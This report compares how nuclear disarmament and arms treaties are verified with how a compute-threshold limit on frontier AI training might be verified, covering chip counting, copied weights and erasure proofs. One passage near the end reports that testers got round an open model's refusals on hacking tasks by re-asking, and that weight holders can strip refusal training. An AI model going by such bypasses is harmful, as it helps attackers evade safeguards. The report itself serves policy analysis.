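# How Verifying Limits on AI Development Differs from Verifying Nuclear Disarmament

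## How nuclear limits are checked and what a limit on AI would need

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Most of governments' experience with it comes from nuclear weapons. For more than fifty years inspectors have weighed plutonium, measured missiles and looked for hidden nuclear plants, and people who want international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often propose something similar for computer chips and data centres. AI is harder to verify in some ways. Anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it like any other file, the chips that train it are also used by ordinary businesses, and the technology changes within months. In other respects AI may be easier, because a chip, unlike uranium, could in principle keep a signed record of the computations it runs.

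Part of the difficulty is that "nuclear verification" covers several different tasks. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) observe that AI thinkers move freely between two of them: inspecting civilian nuclear industry and checking compliance with arms treaties between states. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) treat disarmament as a further task, and the most demanding, because inspectors must confirm that a state could not easily rebuild what it gave up.

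### Safeguards on civilian material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs a system of inspections called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. They may keep their nuclear power stations, which makes checking harder because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can be rearranged to enrich it for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, which can also be used in bombs.

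The IAEA concentrates on fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) because every nuclear weapon requires it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that obtaining this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

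The basic method is material accountancy, a form of bookkeeping with a physical audit. A state declares its facilities and reports what nuclear material each one holds. Over any accounting period:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

With perfect measurement and no theft, the answer would be zero. But scales are imprecise and some material stays in a plant's pipes, so inspectors treat the result statistically. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets a "high" probability of detecting a diversion at 90 per cent and a "low" one at 20 per cent, and usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less.

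On site, inspectors count items, weigh cans, read radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. They measure many containers roughly to detect whether a few have been emptied, and a random sample precisely to detect whether a little has been taken from many. Seals and cameras reduce the need to repeat measurements. If a seal is intact and the recording shows nobody near the store, the last measurement is still valid. Inspectors also compare the building with the floor plans that the state has submitted.

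The IAEA sets standards for how much missing nuclear material matters and how soon its loss should be detected. It measures the amount in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making one bomb can't be ruled out. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing and are not critical masses. The IAEA also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, and sets a timeliness goal for detecting a sudden diversion. The 2001 edition of the glossary lists these goals.

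| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

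Both numbers have critics. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats the argument. By that standard, the significant quantity for plutonium would be about one kilogram. The deadline for metal also looks generous because it is three or four times as long as the conversion time. A state with everything ready could in principle finish the metal parts of a bomb before the next scheduled check. The IAEA relaxes the goals further for states where it has concluded that no undeclared activity exists.

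Checking a state's accounts of its nuclear material cannot reveal what it never declared. After Iraq's hidden programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA's board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. States can adopt it alongside the original agreement, and it gives inspectors access to many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

### Treaties between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other without the IAEA. The Soviet government refused inspectors for fear of espionage, so under the two countries' first agreements, in 1972, each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence (known as national technical means), which required no entry to the other's territory. The Soviets accepted inspectors in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500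 km. Inspectors visited missile bases and watched crews destroy the missiles. Under the INF Treaty and the later START I treaty, teams of 30 monitors also lived beside a few missile assembly plants and checked what came out of the gates.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty in this line. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to *New START Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of movements in between. Each could also make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At these bases, the inspectors arrived at short notice, and the host declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, were on each missile. The inspectors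 then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The host could cover the cones to hide their shape, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

The order matters because the host had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before learning which one the inspectors would choose. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks in a year would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of exposing at least one of them. From February 2011 until the pandemic halted visits in 2020, the two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

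The loss of inspections under New START showed what they add to satellite monitoring. Russia refused inspections from 2022 and stopped sending data in February 2023. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did nothing on a large scale above the limits during 2024. However, U.S. officials could not determine whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 warheads, and thought it might have exceeded that number by a small amount for part of the year. The report also acknowledges that inspections and data would not have removed all of that doubt.

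New START expired in February 2026 and no treaty has replaced it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's nuclear build-up. President Trump had rejected President Putin's offer to keep observing the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no negotiations have begun.

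### The missing precedent for dismantling warheads

None of these treaties included a way to verify that a warhead had been dismantled. Negotiators were worried about a surprise first strike, which could not use warheads in storage. They therefore counted the missiles, submarines and bombers that deliver warheads, and used counting rules for the warheads themselves. Under New START, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and a warhead moved from a missile into storage no longer counted.

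Governments and laboratories have studied the direct inspection of warheads for decades, and several have rehearsed it, but Mayhew and colleagues find no treaty that has used it. The closest case is South Africa, which dismantled its own small arsenal and then let the IAEA in. Inspectors had access "any time, anywhere" and used it to reconstruct the programme's history and judge whether the government had declared everything. In another partial case, American monitors followed Russian weapons-grade uranium as plants diluted it into reactor fuel. Their evidence covered the uranium only after it had left any weapon.

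Verified nuclear disarmament has mostly not happened, and it would be harder than what has been done so far. Mayhew and colleagues point out that the tolerable error shrinks as arsenals shrink. A 10 per cent error in a count of 4,000 warheads changes little between two large nuclear powers, but once every country is supposed to have none, one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences.

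### The track record

Baker has compiled the record of the nuclear verification systems that states did build. He sorts them into non-proliferation, US–Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has no known major failure. For non-proliferation, that means safeguards with the Additional Protocol, and for arms limits, it means the inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations now monitors the test bans, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

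The IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria under the original safeguards agreements, which were weaker because they lacked the Additional Protocol. None of those programmes had produced a bomb by the time other governments discovered them or their own governments gave them up.

Few known cases test whether nuclear inspections catch cheating. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that appears to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors there found uranium particles at three sites, which Iran struggled to explain. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a safeguarded plant. The only allegation of serious secret cheating under the three arms treaties with extensive inspections came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Inspection may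 have deterred other governments, or few may have wanted to cheat in the first place. It is much clearer how the treaties ended. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 in a dispute over compliance that its own commission could not settle, and Russia closed its bases to New START inspectors in August 2022, about three and a half years before the treaty was due to lapse.

### How a frontier AI model is made

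A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights, which start out random. During training, software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment, or token, with the actual one, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds of training, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights towards whatever succeeded. The result is a file of weights. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference and does not change the weights.

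Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. By a common rule of thumb the first and longest stage of training takes about six operations per token for every weight in use. Take an invented but realistic case of one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An advanced AI chip, a processor specialised for this kind of arithmetic, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 9,500 years to finish, while 50,000 working together would need about 70 days.

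A large training run leaves physical traces. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them into data centres and join them with very fast networks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes such a cluster as an industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain for its chips. The same cluster may also serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

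### An agreement to test the comparison on

A limit on AI could be anything from a ban on certain weapons to a halt in all development, and each would need different checks, so it helps to focus on one agreement. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, proposes a deliberately demanding one. The United States and China would each declare in advance every training run on covered chips that uses more than a set amount of compute. A run above that threshold would be forbidden unless its owner had declared it and accepted monitoring.

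The aim is to give each country enough warning that the other could not take it by surprise, while both go on building stronger models. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive narrow reports from those records, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley assumes that both want this, and admits that a country with a decisive lead might not. He also treats the two-country arrangement as a simplification, since other states host relevant chips and would have to cooperate.

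Daley's agreement would combine features of different nuclear systems. As under New START, two rivals would make declarations to each other. But much of what they declared would be private companies' work on equipment with many uses, and the nuclear experience with that comes from safeguards, which neither the United States nor China has ever accepted in full. In all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including these two, the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities and under voluntary offers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agreement has no counterpart to dismantlement, because nobody would have to give up an existing model.

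An inspector would have to establish several things:

- How many covered chips each country has, and where they are. Without that figure the secretariat cannot tell whether the declared work accounts for the available computing.
- That each declared run matched its declaration. Daley expects a monitor to want information on how the chips connect, how busy they are, what crosses the network and perhaps the training work itself.
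- What the other chips were doing. Inference and small experiments are permitted, and they may occupy the same building as a forbidden run.
- Whether several small runs were really one large run, with the parts spread across companies or countries to keep each below the threshold.
- That no large cluster exists outside the declarations.

The inspector would have to do all this without obtaining the industrial and military secrets held in the same data centres. The threshold also needs continuing review, because better training methods let a developer get more capability from the same compute.

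Daley asks how large an undeclared run the system must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. For a sudden diversion of separated plutonium, the IAEA's figures are 8 kg, a 90 per cent probability at the high setting, and one month. Daley leaves all three open for AI, and the deadline may be the hardest to set. If inspectors discover a run only after the developer has trained the model and copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. In the example above, with 50,000 chips and 70 days, monthly checks would fall at least twice within the run. With 200,000 chips, the same training takes about 17 days and could begin and end between two visits.

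## Three views of the nuclear precedent

Daley's proposed agreement would have inspectors count advanced AI chips somewhat as the IAEA counts plutonium. People who have studied both fields disagree about whether that can work. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes some analysts who welcome nuclear arms control as a guide to competition over AI, and others who consider it an irrelevant distraction from designing something new. There are three views on verification. Some critics think the nuclear precedent is misleading because AI has no controlled material, a physical input that an agreement can count and track because nobody can make the forbidden product without it. Others answer that advanced chips are close enough to one. A third group doubts that the material matters so much, and thinks it matters more what inspectors are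 allowed to see and how much uncertainty governments will accept.

The nuclear comparison already shapes AI policy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) observes that it seems to have prevailed over more than fifty other analogies for AI, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. People use it to support opposing goals. In 2024 a U.S. commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so that America would reach advanced AI first. People who want limits on AI look instead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA.

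### The precedent misleads

In 2023 OpenAI suggested that AI might need a regulator like the IAEA. Critics objected within weeks. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, granted that the idea looked reasonable, since safeguards give confidence that states are not diverting declared material to weapons. But he thought the model was a poor fit for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists two of Stewart's reasons: AI is digital and hard to detect, and non-state actors such as companies do much of the research. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, complained the same month as Stewart that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation.

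*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the fullest short statement of the case against the nuclear comparison. They think the comparison fails for three reasons: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no input that governments can keep others from getting, and its strategic value rises incrementally.

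Horowitz and Kahn pointed out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that the bomb is the use of fission that matters most between states. AI, by contrast, has uses across the economy. Even in armed forces, they expected the most common uses to be ones such as decision-support tools, which are not weapons. The barrier to entry is also fairly low, because many developers release advanced models at least partly as open source, and anyone can then download, copy and modify them. Horowitz and Kahn took seriously the worry that AI could teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction, but in mid-2025 they were uncertain whether the danger was real. They compared AI to a rise in the number of physics PhDs, which might also help a country build such weapons but which nobody regulates as a weapon.

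Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), explain why this breadth matters to an inspector. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but they see a hard line between them. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, two processes they describe as having no peaceful purpose. (France reprocesses spent fuel commercially, so the line is less clear than that.) The United States can therefore offer other countries reactor fuel on condition that they do not enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, where no step in training is unique to dangerous models.

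Horowitz and Kahn's strongest point against copying the IAEA is probably about inputs. They describe the non-proliferation system as, in essence, an export cartel for nuclear materials. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, so governments that hold them can decide who else gets them, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such input.

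Horowitz and Kahn consider chips the closest candidate for an AI counterpart to nuclear material, but they reject the comparison. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and one American company, Nvidia, dominates their design. But smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale despite American export controls. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes, and Horowitz and Kahn expect them to catch up eventually. They see export controls as providing a temporary advantage, and the policy question as how to use it.

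Better algorithms and model designs also raise performance, which would further weaken a chip cartel. If freely available models that slightly trail the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, governments have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and controlling the few frontier companies is no longer enough to control the uses that matter. The finished model is software, and its makers usually want to spread it because they profit from it.

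The remaining difference concerns what a country gains by crossing a line. A state either has nuclear weapons or it does not, and even one old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it. Horowitz and Kahn, writing days after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, place AI with aircraft carriers, combustion engines and electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform. They allow an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might give whoever built it first a lasting lead. Having it or not would then matter as much as it does with nuclear weapons. But they call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and add that AI short of it is valuable anyway.

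Gradual value complicates verification because it gives an inspector no obvious quantity to look for. Panda makes this point in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), under the motto "fissile material is not compute". He writes that only two isotopes are suitable for the cores of nuclear weapons, and that physics largely determines how much of each makes a bomb. This allows the IAEA to set a significant quantity. He thinks an equivalent figure for compute would be much harder to set, because a model's danger also depends on its data, its architecture and how its developers trained it. Ownership differs too, since states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private firms design, make and distribute chips all over the world.

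Panda adds that a decisive advance in AI might not be obvious when it happens. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb to the world. In 1949 American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, though analysts argued about whether the traces came from a weapon. AI may instead improve step by step while companies and armed forces adopt it, leaving no single event for a monitor to detect.

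Panda also wrote a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Christopher LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, about the problems with the nuclear analogy. Gibbons quotes their remark that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Unlike a government guarding a bomb, a company that trains a model generally wants customers to use it.

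Horowitz and Kahn would therefore set the IAEA aside and look to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, and to the law of the sea. These set rules for the safe and coordinated use of things that many states and people already have. They argue that governments also have institutions for most areas where people would apply AI, from consumer safety and bank lending to weapons testing, and could update them. Working on an "IAEA for AI" would, in their view, take time away from this. Their approach also changes the purpose of verification. An aviation authority checks that airlines fly safely and doesn't have to prove that a country has no aeroplanes. An inspector under Daley's agreement would have a task closer to the second, because he or she would have to establish that no undeclared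 training run had taken place.

In February 2026, more than 60 experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks reached a similar conclusion about institutions at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in Washington. They doubted that anyone could create a complete AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation system, but several thought voluntary commitments, exchanges between allies and small areas of agreement were plausible places to start. Other critics oppose the aim itself. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the observation that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it.

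### Chips can do the work of fissile material

People who favour controlling chips accept several of these points. Their claim is that no state can train a frontier model out of knowledge alone. Developers need data, algorithms and compute, and only compute depends on equipment that somebody has to manufacture and deliver. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They think four properties make compute a good place to apply rules:

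- It is detectable. Frontier training needs a large, power-hungry cluster.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, while anyone who holds data, algorithms or a finished model can pass on a copy.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and engineers know how fast each type runs.
- A few companies dominate the main steps in making it, so governments would have to deal with only a small number of suppliers.

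A compute threshold is possible only because compute can be quantified. An inspector can multiply the number of chips at a site by their maximum speed and the length of a period to get an upper limit on how much training the site could have done in that time. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for the quality of a company's data or the skill of its engineers.

The comparison may even favour chips on one point. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the supply chain for advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the dual-use goods list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The same paper suggests international rules could therefore focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

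Sastry and his colleagues mainly take from nuclear policy the idea of controlling an input. Hatz reports that they acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, and such a release could undermine any control that works through hardware.

Baker tests the idea against the history of nuclear negotiations. He begins with the similarities that make the history relevant. In both fields, verification would have to:

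- restrict companies as well as governments
- protect sensitive information
- stand up to adversaries with ample resources
- keep track of a whole country's stock of items that have civilian as well as military uses.

The main difference he lists is that governments probably have less political will to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority when he wrote in 2023. He thought the difference might shrink as the risks became more pressing. By September 2026, Panda and McKeon were responding to public calls to "pace" frontier development.

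Baker limits his argument to training models on large numbers of specialised chips, and to checking that training through mechanisms on the chips themselves. A treaty might, for example, require a developer to stop training a large model once it reached a certain level on an objective test of its skill at cyberattacks. Early research by Shavit suggested that the mechanisms might be feasible without exposing secrets or wasting much computing, though they needed more development.

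He then takes the concerns that shaped nuclear negotiations, among them secrecy, cost, industrial competitiveness, privacy, sovereignty and the need for new laws, and identifies the main ones that hardware checks on AI seem likely to raise. For each, he asks what preparation could reduce it and whether what remained would be manageable. He counts a difficulty as manageable if governments adopted a nuclear verification system despite one at least roughly as great, and the system worked.

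The first problem is secrecy, since companies and armed forces would fear that inspections exposed their data and software to spies or saboteurs. They might have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly every state has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The contents of the chips are more sensitive, so Baker relies on engineers to develop inspection methods that reveal little beyond whether a chip's owner has kept the rules. Some unease would remain about letting foreigners and their equipment so close to secrets, but he notes that states accepted this in the nuclear case.

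Inspectors would have to visit data centres to confirm that the chips still had their verification mechanisms and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker roughly estimates that these visits would be about as expensive and disruptive as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less so. The estimate holds only if the rules cover compute-intensive development in data centres and consumer chips cannot be used to get around them. The mechanisms could also make chips more expensive or slower, and Baker adds that research would have to reduce both effects.

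The last obstacle is that diplomats have no established practice of inspecting AI hardware, and few officials have the legal powers to do it. Baker proposes starting with a limited system whose powers and methods can grow. All the strongest nuclear systems had weaker predecessors. Safeguards covered only research reactors before they extended to every nuclear facility in a country, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones, where more was at stake. A visible failure can speed up this growth, as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme did.

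He concludes that the foreseeable challenges would fall to levels that states have managed before if engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are working on, and if governments build an incomplete system that they can quickly extend once they have the will. He leaves aside whether a treaty would be desirable and whether negotiations might fail for other reasons. He also assumes that countries outside the treaty would have to be cautious, behind in AI development, or restrained in some way.

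Baker takes the obstacles one by one, which makes the argument easy to check, but the precedent for each may come from a different nuclear system. The superpowers disclosed missile bases to each other, and states without nuclear weapons accept the burden of inspections in a civilian industry. An AI agreement between the United States and China would require both countries to accept both kinds of burden together, and Baker's comparisons do not show that they would.

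### Access and political judgement matter more than the material

The third view is that successful verification depends mainly on how much the parties let inspectors see and on whether governments can agree how much evidence is enough. The main support for this view comes from the history of nuclear verification. Panda and McKeon acknowledge that the available technology has been a limit, but they think the primary obstacles have been political, both within countries and between them, and they expect the same of AI.

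They also point to the range of arrangements governments have accepted. Verification under the INF Treaty was extremely intrusive, while the sensor network for nuclear tests is entirely remote. Both serve to limit nuclear weapons, but governments wanted to check different behaviour and would tolerate different kinds of access. Daley makes a related point using the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Washington and Moscow were divided by a single number, the annual quota of on-site inspections.

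People can hold this view without believing that chips resemble plutonium. Panda rejects that equation, yet he and McKeon describe verification as one area where an otherwise troubled analogy gives useful guidance. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, another essay in AI Frontiers, goes furthest, proposing that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof technology. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) emphasize domestic politics, arguing that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

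### Using the comparison where the two fields differ

In all these arguments, the nuclear precedent is a possible template. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, studied how scholars use it. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to discuss governing AI, and found 43. Some are about the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the bomb. Others cover strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, or safety regulation within a country.

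Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. One use is to supply concepts that don't depend on chips behaving like plutonium. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to a world in which rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects, and call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction". Stafford and colleagues combine theories of arms races and patent races, and find that investing in safety can sometimes increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

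Boudreaux and colleagues also draw lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control nuclear raw materials and hold a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they warn that AI proposals that preserve one country's lead will seem no fairer to its rivals. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Ord draws a lesson about secrecy from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He argues that even with security at that level, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak, so a developer could not count on a long lead for safety work.

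Finally, the nuclear record makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and American officials drew up a detailed plan for it. Neither effort established international control, but Zaidi and Dafoe argue that they show that a new technology can briefly make governments consider proposals they would normally dismiss.

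Hatz finds much pessimism about verification itself. Many of the works mention that AI is software, that it changes fast, that outsiders cannot easily see how it works, and that development is spread across many companies and countries. She treats Baker as the main counterexample. Hickey concludes from the INF Treaty that designers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors would have something to check. Several scholars recommend shared norms, voluntary transparency and regular contact between experts where formal verification looks out of reach.

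The review included only works that drew lessons from a nuclear case, so its sample leans towards people who thought the comparison worth making. It shows much more about what they used the comparison for than about how often it misled them. Hatz also distinguishes the uses she defends from copying a policy directly, which she agrees requires close similarity between the two fields. Counting chips to enforce a threshold is much closer to copying, so the differences still have to be weighed one by one.

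### Where the views part

The three views differ most on the copying of trained models. Horowitz and Kahn argue that trying to stop a trained model from spreading is futile, because it is software that its owner has commercial reasons to distribute. Advocates of chip control mostly want to act earlier, while a model is still in training and needs a large cluster. That helps only if governments can accept the models that already exist, and if a forbidden training run is discovered before anyone has moved the weights elsewhere.

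They also disagree about whether inspectors could count chips and find hidden ones. Sastry and colleagues think the hardware is countable and large clusters are hard to hide. Panda thinks nobody can say how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model. If so, inspectors could count the chips accurately and still not know what to conclude. Smuggling is a separate worry, because inspectors would not notice that a chip was missing if it had never entered the inventory.

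Telling peaceful from military uses is a problem even when every chip is in its declared location. Klyman and Piliero think the two can be separated in the nuclear industry but not in AI. Baker hopes that mechanisms on the chips could reveal enough about a training run to separate them. Hickey proposes that engineers build the distinction into AI systems.

Any of these checks would bring inspectors close to secrets, and people disagree about what to do first. Baker wants privacy-preserving tools before a strong agreement. Others would put access first. They think governments could open AI companies to auditors now if they wanted to, and that better tools will not persuade a government that does not want to.

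As training methods improve, a threshold that catches every dangerous run this year may miss some next year. Baker would keep updating the threshold. Horowitz and Kahn see the same trend as a reason to doubt that chips will remain the input that matters, and several scholars in Hatz's review doubt that international institutions can keep up with the technology.

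## Trained models can be copied and warheads cannot

Material accountancy works because removing a kilogram of plutonium from a store leaves a kilogram less to count. Copying a model's weights, however, leaves the original file unchanged. A data centre that has sent a model to ten other places has the same files on its disks as one that has sent it nowhere, so an inspector who compares the disks with the declaration will find no discrepancy in either case.

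Copying is also quick. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10¹⁰ bits a second:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

In the earlier example, training a model of this size took 50,000 chips about 70 days, but the trained model fits on a pocket-sized drive.

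Inspectors can account for plutonium by adding up receipts, shipments and stocks, because every gram in one column has come out of another. This method doesn't work for trained models, because they can be copied. A developer can declare three copies of a model, show an inspector all three and keep a fourth anywhere in the world, so the inspector's count is only ever a minimum. Knowing how many training runs took place doesn't help either, since a single undeclared run could supply any number of data centres, including some in countries that have never trained a large model.

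### Proving that a file is gone

Suppose a government finds a forbidden model and its owner agrees to delete it. An inspector can check that a device has erased its memory by using a method called a proof of secure erasure. In the simplest version, the inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks it to prove that it holds all of that data, which would leave no room for anything else.

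*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) explains that a device can easily defeat a memory-erasure test if a second machine computes the proof for it, so most earlier designs assumed that the device was cut off from any network. The paper's own protocols work even when a second machine is helping, if communication with it is relatively slow. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran the first practical tests of such protocols in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* and found them feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds.

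Those tests dealt with cheap connected devices that might carry malware, which are very different from a data centre with thousands of drives. Even if engineers made the method work in a data centre, the proof would cover only the machines the inspector examined, so someone who had copied the model elsewhere a week earlier could pass every test without faking a result.

Once a model's weights have spread, no one can recall them. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model began to circulate online in 2023. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the company at first fought to take the copies down, but a few months later it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the sharing of weights as irreversible, but it adds that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a real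 barrier to casual misuse. Such removals would not do much to stop a government.

The owner also loses control over how people use the copies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company can monitor customers, ban them or withdraw a model only while it controls access. People who hold the weights can undo much of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused when AISI tested it on hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

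Because a trained model can be copied, inspectors need to find a forbidden run before it finishes. A government that learns late of a plutonium theft can still search for a fixed amount of material, but a finished model may already be in several countries. Daley therefore wants evidence from the chips during training and a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

### Following a warhead through a building

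A warhead is in one place at a time, so inspectors can follow it by keeping a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where it has been and who could have touched it.

In June 2009, Norway and the United Kingdom held a rehearsal of warhead dismantlement in Norway, which they described in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, played inspectors from a state without them. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of a plutonium core.

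Before work began, the inspectors had the dismantling area swept with gamma and neutron detectors to check for other radioactive sources. Staff then monitored every person, container and piece of equipment that went in or out, except the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts. The dismantlement took several days, and every night the core went into a secured store. At agreed points the hosts presented it in a sealed container, a different one each time. Afterwards the area was swept again, in case someone had left material behind, and the core was placed in a monitored store.

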